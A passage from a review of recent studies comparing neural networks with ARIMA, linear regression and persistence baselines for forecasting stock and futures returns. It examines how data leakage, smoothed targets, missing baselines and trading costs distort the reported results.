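A chart strengthens the illusion, because on a plot 15 centimetres wide that covers 966 trading days, copying shifts the forecast right by less than a fifth of a millimetre, and the two lines seem to coincide. *Asset Price Forecasting using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) calls this shift the "forecasting lag", shows that it becomes obvious when the chart covers fewer days, and suggests forecasting returns instead of prices. Another check is to correlate the predicted change from today's price with the actual change. An exact copy always predicts zero change, so the correlation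 can't be calculated.

### Recent studies with different winners

Papers from 2025 and 2026 disagree about which model is best. *StockBot 2.0* (Mohanty, 2026) compared seven networks, all with the same default settings, on Apple and Microsoft shares between 2010 and 2020. Its subtitle says that plain LSTMs outperform transformer-based forecasting. The plain LSTM had the lowest error in two of the eight comparisons, which covered two stocks, two horizons and two ways of running the forecasts. Both were for Apple one day ahead. For Microsoft one day ahead, a design that combines an LSTM with attention did better than the plain LSTM with both ways of running the forecasts.

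Mohanty ran no ARIMA model, linear regression or persistence forecast, and one result suggests that the LSTM would have struggled to beat persistence. Its error was 0.306 in standardised units when it received Apple's actual price every day, but 0.256 when it received its own earlier forecasts instead. The latest price is by far the most useful input for forecasting the next one, so the higher error with actual prices means that the LSTM was using them poorly.

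ARIMA did best in *Multi-Model Approach for Stock Price Prediction and Trading Recommendations* (2025), which covers Apple, Coca-Cola, Nvidia, Pfizer and Tesla. It had the lowest or nearly the lowest squared error on most of these stocks, with about 125 test days for each. The linear regression is hard to compare with the other models because it forecast the price five days ahead, while they forecast the next day. This study also lacks a persistence baseline.

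When the paper's LSTM was given raw prices, its forecasts flattened out or diverged once a stock's price moved outside its range in the training data. Dividing the prices in each window by the last price before that window largely solved this, because the network then forecast a relative change instead of a price level.

*Comparing Traditional Time Series Models and Deep Learning Approaches* (Nyuhai Liu, 2025) found that a GRU predicted Apple's closing price in 2024 with an RMSE of $5.38, compared with $6.96 for ARIMA and $12.89 for an LSTM. The networks used 40-day windows of prices, volume and more than 30 technical indicators, while ARIMA used past prices. Although the LSTM had the largest error, its forecasts had a higher correlation with the actual price than ARIMA's (0.978 against 0.970), because being consistently too high or too low does not reduce correlation.

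Persistence would probably have beaten all three. Apple traded at around $200 that year and typically moved by about 1.4% a day, so persistence would have had an RMSE of roughly $3. ARIMA's error is strangely large for a model that contains persistence as a special case. Liu refitted it every ten days. If it forecast all ten days from each refit, its expected RMSE would be about $7, almost exactly what Liu reports. That would have put ARIMA at a disadvantage, because the GRU had the latest close every day. Liu mentions only the opposite problem, that ARIMA was the only model refitted during the test. When Nyuhai Liu had the models forecast returns, the correlations were close to zero and the forecasts had the right sign on 50–56% of days.

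A linear model also outperformed neural networks in Liu Jieni (2026), *A Search-Then-Forecast Transformer Framework for Mid-Term Stock Price Prediction*. The models predicted the stock price of Luoyang Molybdenum, a Chinese mining company, for each of the next 20 trading days. The linear model was an ARMA model with GARCH volatility, fitted only to that stock's recent prices. The neural networks, a bidirectional LSTM and several transformers, received compressed versions of 73 price, volume and technical features and were also trained on four similar stocks. Liu Jieni repeated the comparison with ten input window lengths, from 120 to 300 days.

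ARMA-GARCH had the lowest RMSE at all ten lengths, between 1.57 and 1.69 yuan. The best transformer's RMSE was 1.4% to 17% higher. On the same test data, ARMA-GARCH had a mean absolute error 3–6% lower than persistence, and that transformer's was 3–5% lower. The LSTM did worse than persistence at most lengths. Enlarging another transformer from 0.6 million to 7.5 million weights raised its RMSE by about 12% on average, to well above that of persistence.

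The same study reports R² relative to the average price in the input window, which is an easy baseline to beat. Every model had an R² above 0.9, including the enlarged transformer whose absolute error was up to 18% higher than persistence's. Over a few months a stock drifts far from its past average, so any forecast that starts near the current price gets a high R².

The networks lost despite an advantage they should not have had. Liu Jieni reserved the last tenth of the target stock's windows for testing but put all the windows of the four similar stocks into the pool for training and validation, so the networks could train on how those stocks moved during the test months.

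This is still weak evidence for ARMA-GARCH. With the shortest input window, the test contains 88 forecasts that start on successive days, so they cover only about five separate 20-day periods. The ten window lengths reuse nearly the same months, and each network ran with a single seed. The stock's price also roughly quadrupled over the four-year sample, so a forecast that extended its recent rise might have beaten persistence by as much.

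The other studies have similar limits. By the earlier rule of thumb, 15 divided by R², 125 test days can show an improvement over persistence only if the model predicts at least 12% of the variance of returns, and a full year only if it predicts at least 6%. Samples of this size are large enough to show that a set-up fails badly, or that a claimed 85% improvement doesn't carry over to other data, but too small to rank models that predict less than 1% of the variance. The choice of stocks is also a problem, because researchers who pick Apple, Nvidia or Tesla already know how well these shares did. Liu Jieni avoided this by drawing the stock at random from an index.

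### Sitaula and Opitz: 720 networks against persistence

Sitaula and Opitz ran the same kind of test with a persistence baseline, a longer test period and many repetitions. Besides the five linear regressions described earlier, they trained LSTMs and simple recurrent networks to forecast the next day's S&P 500 close from five-day windows of the same inputs. They tried 12 designs of each network type, with one to three layers. They used validation data to choose the learning rate and other training settings, then trained every design 30 times from different random starting weights.

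The table shows the design that Sitaula and Opitz selected from each group. The last column gives the out-of-sample R² against persistence, calculated from the RMSEs.

| Model | RMSE (index points) | Standard deviation over 30 runs | R² against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 | – | 0% |
| Best linear regression (lasso) | 54.63 | – | −5.6% |
| LSTM, one layer | 54.06 | 0.56 | −3.4% |
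| LSTM, two layers | 54.41 | 0.50 | −4.8% |
| Simple recurrent network, one layer | 56.27 | 0.83 | −12.0% |
| Simple recurrent network, three layers | 53.97 | 0.31 | −3.1% |
| Average forecast of ten one-layer LSTMs | 53.90 | – | −2.8% |
| Average forecast of ten three-layer recurrent networks | 53.71 | – | −2.1% |

None of the 24 network designs had an average RMSE below that of persistence, which forecasts each close by repeating the last one, and the worst averaged 58.79. An LSTM had a lower average RMSE than five kinds of linear regression, but the persistence baseline shows that both kinds of model forecast worse than repeating the last close.

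Extra layers had no consistent effect. They helped the simple recurrent networks, but the best LSTM had one layer. The RMSE of a recurrent design with one layer varied by 7 points from run to run.

Averaging the forecasts of ten networks cancels some of the randomness from their starting weights. It lowered the RMSE by 0.16 points for the LSTM and 0.26 for the recurrent network, but both still had higher RMSEs than persistence. The Diebold–Mariano statistics were 1.35 and 1.15 in favour of persistence, with p-values of 0.18 and 0.25, so the networks' higher errors could be due to chance. Sitaula and Opitz had picked both network designs for their low test errors, which should have favoured the networks.

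With 966 test days, a model would need an R² of about 1.6% for its advantage over persistence to show up reliably. Sitaula and Opitz acknowledge that their test has little power, and the test can't rule out a smaller but still valuable advantage. The result also comes from a single split of the data.

The choice of target also matters, because the index stood at about 4,500 when the test began and later passed 6,000, so the networks had to forecast levels they had never seen in training. If they had forecast the daily change and added it to the last close, they could have matched persistence exactly by forecasting zero. The study is therefore strong evidence against networks that forecast index levels, but weaker evidence about whether a network could forecast returns. The authors recommend trying returns, volatility or direction as targets.

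### How an error of 55 becomes 34

Sitaula and Opitz also attribute the much lower errors that other papers report on the same task to three practices: smoothing the prices used for scoring, leaving out the persistence baseline, and reporting the best of many runs. They estimate that together these practices can make a model with a true RMSE of about 55 points appear to have one of about 34, with no baseline for comparison. They give no separate table for the 34-point figure. A real forecast with that RMSE would predict 59% of the variance of daily changes.

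Smoothing has the largest effect. Many studies use a wavelet transform to split prices into slow and fast movements, then remove the small fast ones as noise. Training a network on smoothed prices is legitimate if it is scored on real ones. But smoothing the test prices as well removes much of the unpredictable movement from the target. Sitaula and Opitz estimate the effect at 10–20 points.

A three-day average is a simple stand-in for a wavelet and shows that an effect of this size is realistic. Let the smoothed price be

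$$\tilde P_t = \frac{P_{t-1}+P_t+P_{t+1}}{3} ,$$

and let prices follow a random walk whose daily steps $\varepsilon$ have a standard deviation of 50 points. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's smoothed price with today's actual price makes the error

$$\tilde P_{t+1}-P_t = \frac{2\varepsilon_{t+1}+\varepsilon_{t+2}}{3} ,$$

which has a standard deviation of 37. The forecast is still plain persistence, but its RMSE has fallen by a quarter. Using today's smoothed price as the forecast brings it down to 29.

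When a paper leaves out persistence, a reader who sees a network's RMSE of 34 next to a linear regression's 55 has no reason to suspect the target. If the paper also scored persistence against the smoothed prices, persistence's RMSE would drop too, which would show that smoothing had made the target easier to predict.

Sitaula and Opitz estimate that reporting only the best run lowers the RMSE by another 1–3 points. The best of their 180 single-layer recurrent networks had an RMSE of 52.99, which beat persistence, but every design in that group averaged above 56.

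### Leakage from decomposing or scaling the whole series

Smoothed prices do more damage when they are also inputs. In the example above, today's smoothed price contains tomorrow's actual price, and anyone who knows the last two closes can solve for it:

$$P_{t+1} = 3\tilde P_t - P_t - P_{t-1} .$$

This is a linear equation, so even ordinary regression would fit it and forecast a random walk perfectly. Wavelets and similar methods mix in later prices in more complicated ways, but a flexible network can partly undo this mixing.

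Many forecasting papers use a technique called decomposition. Empirical mode decomposition, for example, separates a series into components ranging from fast oscillations to a slow trend. A network forecasts each component, and the sum of these forecasts is the forecast for the series. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) reports that many published studies decompose the entire series once, then divide the components into training and test data. It cites earlier work showing that adding even one new observation substantially changes the components already computed. The review *Deep learning models for price forecasting of financial time series* (2023) lists this leakage of test data into training as a limitation of these methods and says that it raises their reported accuracy.

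In 2017 Bao, Yue and Rao published a well-known study of a system that smooths index prices with wavelets, compresses the inputs with an autoencoder, a type of neural network, and forecasts with an LSTM. Jonathan Kinlay's *Quality Research vs. Poor Research* describes the paper's chief claim as one-day-ahead accuracy of 90–95% on indices including the S&P 500, and criticises the paper for giving very little detail about its method. The HackerNoon post *Can a Wavelet Transform & Stacked Auto-Encoders help improve a Long Short Term Memory predictor for Equity Indices?* tried the wavelet step with a basic LSTM that predicted direction.

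| Treatment of the prices | Directional accuracy |
|---|---|
| No wavelet transform | Just over 50% |
| Wavelet transform over the whole series | Mid to high 60s |
| Wavelet transform at each step | Below 50% |

Stronger smoothing of the whole series raised the accuracy further. The experiment was informal, with rounded figures, and doesn't establish what Bao, Yue and Rao's own program did. But the gain came entirely from including later prices in the transform.

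Research on electricity found the same pattern. *Analysis of Empirical Mode Decomposition-based Load and Renewable Time Series Forecasting* (2020) compared decomposing the whole series, decomposing it in real time, and not decomposing it. For electricity demand one hour ahead, decomposing the whole series gave the smallest errors and decomposing in real time the largest. The paper attributes this to the end of the series, where a forecaster needs the components but has no later values to help determine them.

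Researchers still use decomposition to predict stocks. *A decomposition-integration framework coupling singular spectrum analysis with a volatility-adaptive LSTM* (2026) combines a noise filter, a decomposition and a modified LSTM. Such a design can be sound if the researcher repeats the filtering and decomposition for each test day, using only the prices known by that day.

Scaling prices using data from after the training period is a milder form of leakage. Suppose a stock's lowest price is $20, it trades at a record $100 when the training data end, and it later reaches $180. Scaling the training prices to run from 0 to 1 should put $100 at 1. If the researcher scales the whole series instead, $100 becomes 0.5, and every later price stays between 0 and 1. For a single stock, this mostly means that the network doesn't have to predict values above 1, where LSTMs trained on raw prices tend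 to fail. The leak is worse when one network trains on many stocks. A stock that ends the training period at 0.5 must trade higher at some point in the series, so if it hasn't already, it will do so later.

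## Benchmarks that give many models the same past prices

One stock's history is too short to rank models that predict less than 1% of the variance of its returns. Benchmarks reduce this problem by testing many models on many series, with the same data and test dates for every model. Two benchmarks from 2026 rely almost entirely on the past values of each series, and their results seem to conflict. In one, no family of models forecast returns better than the historical average. In the other, the best recurrent network had three times the Sharpe ratio of the best linear model.

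### Twenty-five datasets, each series forecast from its own past

*An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (Bejarano, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compares about a dozen methods on stocks, bonds, currencies, commodities, options and bank data. It follows a standard academic paper on each market when cleaning the data, because choices such as which stale prices to drop can change which model wins. Each model receives only past values of the series it forecasts, with no outside predictors such as interest rates.

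The classical methods include ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. FTSFR's *Financial Time Series Forecasting Repository*, a course page about the project's data and code, lists transformers and N-BEATS, a feed-forward network built from stacked blocks, among the neural networks.

The figures below come from *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026), a summary by the Office of Financial Research, the US Treasury office where Bejarano works. It groups the methods into families and reports R² relative to the historical average.

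| Data | Family | Median MASE | Median R² | Mean R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns (12 datasets) | Historical average | 0.746 | 0% | 0% |
| | Classical | 0.832 | −3.8% | −7.9% |
| | Hybrid | 0.812 | −2.5% | −34.7% |
| | Deep learning | 0.726 | −2.9% | −25.8% |
| Basis spreads (5 datasets) | Historical average | 1.784 | 0% | 0% |
| | Classical | 0.691 | 56.9% | 42.8% |
| | Hybrid | 0.465 | 62.1% | 55.2% |
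| | Deep learning | 0.492 | 62.4% | 54.1% |
| Other (8 datasets) | Historical average | 1.823 | 0% | 0% |
| | Classical | 0.818 | 3.0% | 26.4% |
| | Hybrid | 0.786 | 9.7% | 31.8% |
| | Deep learning | 0.805 | 4.4% | 12.4% |

Every model family has a negative median R² on returns. The hybrids and networks have mean R² values far below their medians, so they must have failed badly on some datasets.

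Deep learning nevertheless has the lowest median MASE on returns. Both results can hold because MASE uses absolute errors and R² uses squared ones. Suppose an investment loses 1% in four months out of five and gains 4% in the fifth. Its mean return is zero and its median return is −1%. Always forecasting zero gives a mean absolute error of 1.6 points and a mean squared error of 4. Always forecasting −1% is right in four months out of five, which lowers the mean absolute error to 1.0, but the large miss in the fifth month raises the mean squared error to 5. MASE falls by 38% while R² is −25%, even though each forecast is the same every month. The median MASE and median R² can also come from different datasets.

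A MASE of 0.73 is no achievement on returns anyway, since a forecast of zero scores about 0.71 on pure noise.

Basis spreads are much easier to forecast. A basis spread is the gap between the prices of two nearly equivalent positions, such as borrowing dollars directly and borrowing yen and swapping them into dollars. Arbitrage should close the gap, but when funding is scarce the gap can stay open for weeks, so the latest value is a good predictor of the next one. A linear model can capture most of this persistence. If successive values have a correlation of 0.75, AR(1)'s R² relative to predicting the average is about 0.75², or 56%, which is almost exactly the classical median.

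On basis spreads, deep learning raises the median R² from 56.9% to 62.4% and lowers the median MASE by 29%, but it lowers the mean MASE by only 10%, from 0.756 to 0.677. These gains don't support the Treasury office's statement that the newer methods double predictive accuracy. Errors fall by more than half only relative to the historical average, and the classical methods achieve that too. On bank and intermediary indicators, the hybrids lead on both medians in the table, although the summary lists deep learning as having the best median accuracy. The networks' lead over classical methods on spreads is plausible but not firmly established, because there are only five spread datasets and no standard errors.

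### Futures positions trained on the Sharpe ratio

Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues used daily closing prices for 65 futures and currency series, covering bonds, commodities, energy, exchange rates and stock indices. Their models produce trading positions instead of return forecasts.

For each market, the inputs are returns over one day, one week, one month, three months, six months and a year, all divided by recent volatility. Further inputs compare fast and slow moving averages of the price. A model reads a window of these inputs, usually 84 days long, along with a learned code that identifies the market. A final layer turns the result into a number $\hat y$ between −1, a full short position, and 1, a full long position. The amount invested in market $k$ is

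$$w_{t,k} = \hat y_{t,k}\,\frac{10\%}{\sigma_{t,k}} ,$$

where $\sigma_{t,k}$ is the market's recent volatility. Dividing by volatility stops a turbulent commodity from swamping a calm bond. The portfolio's return $R_{t+1}$ is the average of $w_{t,k}\,r_{t+1,k}$ over all markets, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sqrt{252}\;\frac{\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(R)+\epsilon}} .$$

This loss is the negative of the annualised Sharpe ratio, with a small $\epsilon$ for numerical stability. Unlike squared error, it directly rewards being right on days when positions are large and holding combinations of markets whose losses offset one another.

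Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues first trained their models on data from 1990 to 2010, then retrained them every five years and tested them on data from 2010 to 2024. They trained each design with 50 random seeds, kept the ten runs with the best validation loss and averaged their positions. Keeping five runs out of 25 instead made little difference to the leading network's results.

The table shows eight of the 16 models. AR1x applies an AR(1) to each input. xLSTM is an LSTM with a larger memory and different gates. VLSTM adds a variable selection network that changes the weight on each input from day to day before passing the inputs to an LSTM. PatchTST is a transformer that works on blocks of days, and LPatchTST passes the inputs through an LSTM first. The last column shows the trading cost that would reduce profits to zero, calculated by dividing annual return by annual turnover. One basis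 point is 0.01% of the amount traded.

| Model | Gross Sharpe ratio, 2010–2024 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 | Annual turnover (multiple of capital) | Break-even cost (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR1x | 0.77 | 0.06 | 1.35 | 354 | 2.2 |
| DLinear | 0.64 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 278 | 2.3 |
| iTransformer | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 36 | 10.5 |
| PatchTST | 0.75 | 0.51 | 1.07 | 614 | 1.2 |
| LSTM | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.07 | 948 | 1.6 |
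| xLSTM | 1.79 | 1.69 | 2.00 | 483 | 3.7 |
| LPatchTST | 2.29 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 949 | 2.4 |
| VLSTM | 2.40 | 2.61 | 1.88 | 967 | 2.5 |

Networks with an LSTM component performed best over the full period, while transformers without one did no better than AR1x. But in 2020–2024, AR1x had a higher Sharpe ratio than the plain LSTM.

Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues ran paired t-tests on the daily returns of every pair of models. The six strongest networks typically had t-statistics above 4 against the weaker models, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the test period. Differences among the six were often not significant.

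The comparison with a passive portfolio that holds every market is less reliable. The LSTM earned 14.8% a year and the passive portfolio 4.8%, but the same table gives the LSTM a slightly negative information ratio. That ratio is the LSTM's average return above the passive portfolio's, divided by the standard deviation of the difference, so it can't be negative if these two returns are right.

### Did the linear models get equal tuning?

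Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues used the same validation procedure for every model but gave the linear ones "minimal architectural tuning". A linear model has little architecture to tune, so this matters less than how they fitted it. They trained AR1x, a linear model, step by step like a network, with dropout between 20% and 50% and no option to turn it off. Toner and Darlow had earlier found that a linear regression usually forecasts better when solved exactly than when trained step by step, which suggests that AR1x could have done better. The comparison also lacks a penalised linear regression, a tree ensemble and a simple trend-following rule.

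A better linear baseline would probably narrow the gap. It would have to triple the Sharpe ratio of AR1x to close it.

The networks' results depend on tuning too. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the test with 1 to 2 million weights in every network. VLSTM was already within this range. LPatchTST grew from 0.6 million weights to 1.7 million, and its Sharpe ratio fell from 2.29 to 0.56, below that of AR1x. The plain LSTM's ratio fell from 1.48 to 1.22. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues describe the ranking as essentially unchanged, but LPatchTST dropped from second place almost to the bottom. The evidence that recurrent networks can do well here is stronger than the evidence for any particular design.

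### What a gross Sharpe ratio of 2.4 implies

A Sharpe ratio of 2.4 requires surprisingly little forecasting accuracy. Suppose a forecast has a small correlation $\rho$ with the next day's return, and a trader takes positions in proportion to the forecast. The daily Sharpe ratio is then about $\rho$. Over 252 days and $N$ independent markets, it grows to

$$\mathrm{SR} \approx \rho\sqrt{252\,N} , \qquad\text{so}\qquad R^2 \approx \rho^2 \approx \frac{\mathrm{SR}^2}{252\,N} .$$

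Many of the 65 markets move together. If they are equivalent to 20 independent markets, which is a guess, VLSTM's Sharpe ratio corresponds to an R² of about 0.11% and AR1x's to about 0.01%. That difference is far too small to see in a table where median R² on returns ranges from −2.5% to −3.8%. Both benchmarks can be right, because a model with no visible advantage in squared error can still earn a high gross Sharpe ratio by combining thousands of weak forecasts.

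A Sharpe ratio of 2.4 would still be extraordinary if a fund could earn it. If returns were independent and normally distributed, the fund would lose money in only about one year in 120, compared with more than one in five at a ratio of 0.77. VLSTM was riskier than its Sharpe ratio suggests. It had at least one losing year in the 15-year test, and its largest fall from a peak was 22.9%, whereas independent, normally distributed returns with the same ratio would typically produce a fall of about 12% over that time.

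Some of the profit also comes from thinly traded markets. Three of the 65 contracts, lumber, oats and milk, account for about 22% of VLSTM's gross returns summed across contracts. Adding orange juice, feeder cattle and two rice contracts brings the share to about 36%. Closing prices in such markets can be out of date. Exchanges also limit daily price moves in some of them, so part of a large move may come the next day, when it is predictable but hard to trade. Either effect would make a backtest look better than real trading.

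Trading costs matter because the networks trade so much. VLSTM's annual turnover is 967 times its capital, so each basis point of cost lowers its 24.0% annual return by 9.7 percentage points. At one basis point, which Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues call typical for these futures, its Sharpe ratio would fall to about 1.4 and the plain LSTM's to about 0.5. Above roughly 1.3 basis points, xLSTM, which trades half as much, would overtake VLSTM. At five basis points, VLSTM would lose about 24% a year. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues report that VLSTM stays ahead at every cost up to five basis points, but that is inconsistent with their turnover figures.

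Assuming the same trading cost for every market is crude. VLSTM trades most heavily in short-dated government bonds, where real costs and profits are both low. Its trades in two-year US Treasury notes break even at a trading cost of 0.04 basis points, compared with 7.4 for the S&P 500 and 31 for lumber. Fifteen of the 65 contracts either lose money before costs or break even at less than one basis point.

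### Walk-forward tests on a few stocks

Two other studies from 2026 controlled carefully for leakage and found no advantage for networks in forecasting returns. Some results in both studies reflect the set-up more than the models.

In *A Comparative Study of Transformer-Based and Classical Models for Financial Time-Series Forecasting*, Ting Liu (2026) forecast the next day's return for Nvidia, Tesla, Super Micro, Alphabet, PayPal and Snap. At each step, the models trained on about five years of data, used the next year for validation and forecast each day's return for the following 63 days. The networks received 60-day windows of prices, technical indicators and economic series. Liu delayed the inflation and GDP figures to match their publication dates. At every step, Liu tried 72 settings for ARIMA, 162 for an LSTM and 729 for a transformer, and chose among them using only the validation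 data.

ARIMA had the lowest RMSE for all six stocks.

| Stock | ARIMA | Random forest | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 1.6% | 3.1% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Nvidia | 2.6% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 13.4% |
| Snap | 4.4% | 6.5% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Tesla | 4.1% | 6.8% | 42.7% | 45.5% |

For Tesla, a simple recurrent network had an RMSE of 97%, an absurdly large error for a daily return. Always forecasting zero would probably have matched ARIMA and easily beaten nearly all the networks, but Liu did not include that baseline. A network can learn to forecast something close to zero, so errors this large point to a fault in the set-up. The inputs may be the problem, because prices and GDP drift outside their training range. Liu also used only one random seed. The study is evidence that a network can fail badly even after a large search over settings, but it does not establish how well a sound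 network would forecast.

*Leakage-Controlled Horizon-Specific Model Selection for Daily Equity Forecasting* (Nuñez Perez, Aguilar Mosqueda and colleagues, 2026) forecasts returns one and five days ahead, then converts them to prices. It compares three models against two constant forecasts, zero and the historical average. The models are an LSTM, XGBoost and a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the window. The paper does not include ARIMA or a linear regression.

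For forecasts five days ahead, they also removed training examples whose targets overlapped the test period. Otherwise, the last training targets would have contained returns from the first test days.

All models fitted prices closely, as in the S&P 500 test by Sitaula and Opitz. For returns, R² was close to zero or negative for ArcelorMittal, Dell and the S&P 500, and Diebold–Mariano tests showed no consistent advantage over the constant forecasts.

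In an extra example with Apple, the ranking seems to reverse between returns and prices. One day ahead, the historical average had a return RMSE of 1.19%, lower than the convolutional network's 1.93%. On prices, the network had an RMSE of $4.17 and the historical average $29.99. Nuñez Perez and colleagues conclude that the network tracks prices much better even though it forecasts returns worse.

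The arithmetic points to an error instead. When both forecasts start from the latest price, the price error is roughly the return error times the price. Dividing the price error by the return error gives a realistic share price of about $216 for the network, but about $2,530 for the historical average. The return errors aren't comparable either. Both models have an R² of almost exactly zero, so each RMSE must be close to the standard deviation of the returns in its test. Those standard deviations differ by more than half, which suggests that the models were tested on different days or on differently processed targets. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues prevented this problem by starting every model's evaluation on the same date.

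### When better forecasts earn less

Forecasts can also lose money even when they rank stocks correctly on average. In *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit*, Chang and Lyu (2026) trained models to forecast next-day returns for four separate groups of 50 US stocks. The six inputs were the stock's return, the S&P 500's return and four measures of trading volume and costs. Each model learned from all 50 stocks in a group at once. The tests covered 2022, 2023 and 2024.

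The trading rule was to buy the ten stocks with the highest forecasts and sell short the ten with the lowest. Holdings changed only when the ten highest forecasts were all positive and the ten lowest were all negative. Each trade cost half the gap between the quoted buying and selling prices. The information coefficient in the table is the correlation between forecasts and actual returns.

| Model | Weights | Information coefficient | Average net return per year |
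|---|---|---|---|
| EXAMM | 66 | 0.0106 | 11.0% |
| PatchTST | 16,836 | 0.0069 | −1.6% |
| DLinear | 194 | 0.0067 | 2.8% |
| iTransformer | 817,153 | 0.0046 | −0.3% |
| LSTM | 679 | 0.0035 | −5.6% |
| TimeMixer | 72,997 | 0.0032 | 4.1% |
| Buy and hold | – | – | 2.6% |

PatchTST had a slightly higher information coefficient than DLinear but lost money. TimeMixer, which combines fast and slow movements through feed-forward layers, made a profit with less than half PatchTST's coefficient. The coefficient is calculated across all 50 stocks, whereas the portfolio's return depends on the stocks with the most extreme predictions and on how often it trades.

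EXAMM is a search method that evolves small recurrent networks by adding, removing and recombining connections. Chang and Lyu say all models used default settings, but EXAMM's defaults include generating 10,000 candidate networks and judging them by validation error. The other models had no comparable search. EXAMM's forecasts also rarely triggered a change of holdings. Trading costs reduced its annual return by 0.4 percentage points and the LSTM's by about 4.6, so the trading rule explains part of the difference.

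The statistical evidence for EXAMM is modest. Its net return was 10.6% a year after adjusting for market movements and short-term reversals, with a 95% interval from 1.0% to 20.3% and a p-value of 0.031. If eight independent models had no skill, at least one would reach a p-value that low about 22% of the time. Across the 12 combinations of stock group and year, the difference between EXAMM's information coefficient and DLinear's has a t-statistic of only about 1.1. Chang and Lyu also chose stocks that are in today's S&P 500 and have at least 20 years of history, so companies that failed are missing.

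In a separate test on 50 other stocks, training one EXAMM model on all the stocks gave a 3.7% lower squared error for 2023 than training one per stock. The pooled model's rank correlation with returns was only 0.02, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.04%. So nearly all the improvement must have come from fitting less noise, as the theory of estimation error predicts.

### FinTSB and stocks sorted by their future

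*FinTSB* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported much stronger results for networks. The benchmark has 20 datasets, each with 300 stocks over 250 trading days. The models train on the first 70% of the days, use the next 10% for validation and forecast daily returns over the last 50 days. The training loss combines squared error with a penalty for ranking pairs of stocks in the wrong order. The trading rule is to hold the 30 stocks with the highest forecasts, replacing up to five a day and paying a 0.1% fee.

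After fees, ARIMA had a Sharpe ratio of 0.78 and ridge regression 0.19, compared with 2.08 for an LSTM and 3.56 for Localformer, a transformer that emphasises nearby days. Ridge regression had the lowest squared error of all the models and the lowest Sharpe ratio of those that forecast returns. LightGBM, a tree ensemble, had the highest information coefficient, 0.068, and a Sharpe ratio of 1.68.

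The way Hu and colleagues chose the stocks undermines these numbers. They counted the days each stock rose during the whole period, including the test days. The 300 stocks with the most rising days went into an "uptrend" dataset, the 300 with the fewest into a "downtrend" dataset, and 300 from the middle into a third. A fourth dataset holds stocks with extreme moves.

This sorting can create a pattern that a model can learn. Stocks in the middle group all rose on nearly the same number of days, so a stock that rose unusually often in the last 20 days must rise less often on the other days. Even if returns were pure noise, betting on reversals would have an information coefficient of about 0.014. The LSTM's was 0.028, and many of the other networks had coefficients below 0.02. The effect also exists in the uptrend and downtrend groups, but it is weaker.

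In a test without this sorting, Hu and colleagues also used 12 networks trained on the benchmark to trade the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, throughout 2024. The information coefficients ranged from −0.012 to 0.010, and half were negative. Localformer's coefficient fell from 0.044 to 0.003, and its Sharpe ratio fell from 3.56 to 0.88. All 12 strategies made money, even those with negative coefficients, so the profits probably came mainly from holding shares while the market rose. The test included no linear model.

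### How far target, inputs and training objective explain the split

Results differ within Bejarano and colleagues' benchmark because of what the models predict. The same families of models that couldn't improve on the average for returns had a median R² of around 60% on basis spreads. This doesn't explain the conflict with the futures benchmark, since both benchmarks cover asset returns. The choice of score matters more for that conflict, because an R² of 0.1% looks like failure in one benchmark but can correspond to a Sharpe ratio above 2 in the other.

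VLSTM and AR1x started from the same past returns and moving averages, so inputs can't explain why VLSTM did better. But inputs may explain part of the difference between the benchmarks. The futures models received volatility-adjusted returns over several horizons, whereas Bejarano and colleagues' models had to learn any such patterns from the raw series.

The effect of the training objective is unknown, because none of these studies trained the same models on both squared error and the Sharpe ratio. Training on the Sharpe ratio may favour networks, which can learn to take large positions in some market conditions and small ones in others. Chang and Lyu's LSTM, trained on squared error, did worse than DLinear, which fits this explanation, but their markets, inputs and tuning were different too. A direct test would be to train AR1x, a well-tuned ridge regression and VLSTM on the futures data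 with each objective, then report R² and the Sharpe ratio after realistic costs for each market.

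## Studies of thousands of stocks with many predictors

Past prices leave out most of what investors know about a company, including its size, its accounts and how easily its shares trade. Finance researchers have published hundreds of such characteristics that seem to predict returns, and some studies use them to forecast the returns of thousands of stocks over many months. The best-known of these studies, by Gu and colleagues, compared thirteen models on US stocks and found that neural networks forecast best. It is the strongest published case for networks over linear models. Later studies have tested how much of the networks' advantage remains against better linear models, with predictors chosen without hindsight, and after trading costs.

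### Thirteen models and 920 predictors

Gu and colleagues used nearly 30,000 stocks between March 1957 and December 2016, with more than 6,200 in an average month. They predicted each stock's excess return over the next month from 94 characteristics, such as company size, the past year's return, volatility and accounting ratios. Each month they ranked the stocks on every characteristic and rescaled the ranks to run from −1 to 1, which keeps extreme values from distorting the fit. They used each characteristic both on its own and multiplied by each of eight market-wide variables, such as the Treasury-bill rate. They also added 74 industry indicators, for a total of 94 × 9 + 74 = 920 predictors. To avoid using accounts before they were published, they delayed quarterly figures by at least four months and annual figures by at least six.

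Gu and colleagues first trained the models on data from 1957–1974 and validated them on data from 1975–1986. They refitted the models every year, expanding the training window and rolling the validation period forward. The test covered 1987–2016.

The simplest baseline is a regression on three characteristics: size, momentum, and the ratio of a company's accounting value to its market value. The other linear models use all 920 predictors. Besides the elastic net, they include two that compress the predictors into a few weighted sums and regress returns on those. Principal components regression chooses the sums that keep as much of the predictors' variation as possible, without using returns. Partial least squares gives the most weight to the predictors that forecast returns best on their own.

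The table shows out-of-sample R² for monthly and annual returns, measured against a forecast of zero. The last column shows the annualised Sharpe ratio, before costs, of a long–short portfolio described below.

| Model | Monthly R², all stocks | Monthly R², 1,000 largest | Annual R², all stocks | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable regression | 0.16% | 0.31% | 2.50% | 0.61 |
| Least squares, all predictors | −3.46% | −11.28% | −34.86% | – |
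| Elastic net | 0.11% | 0.25% | 1.78% | 0.39 |
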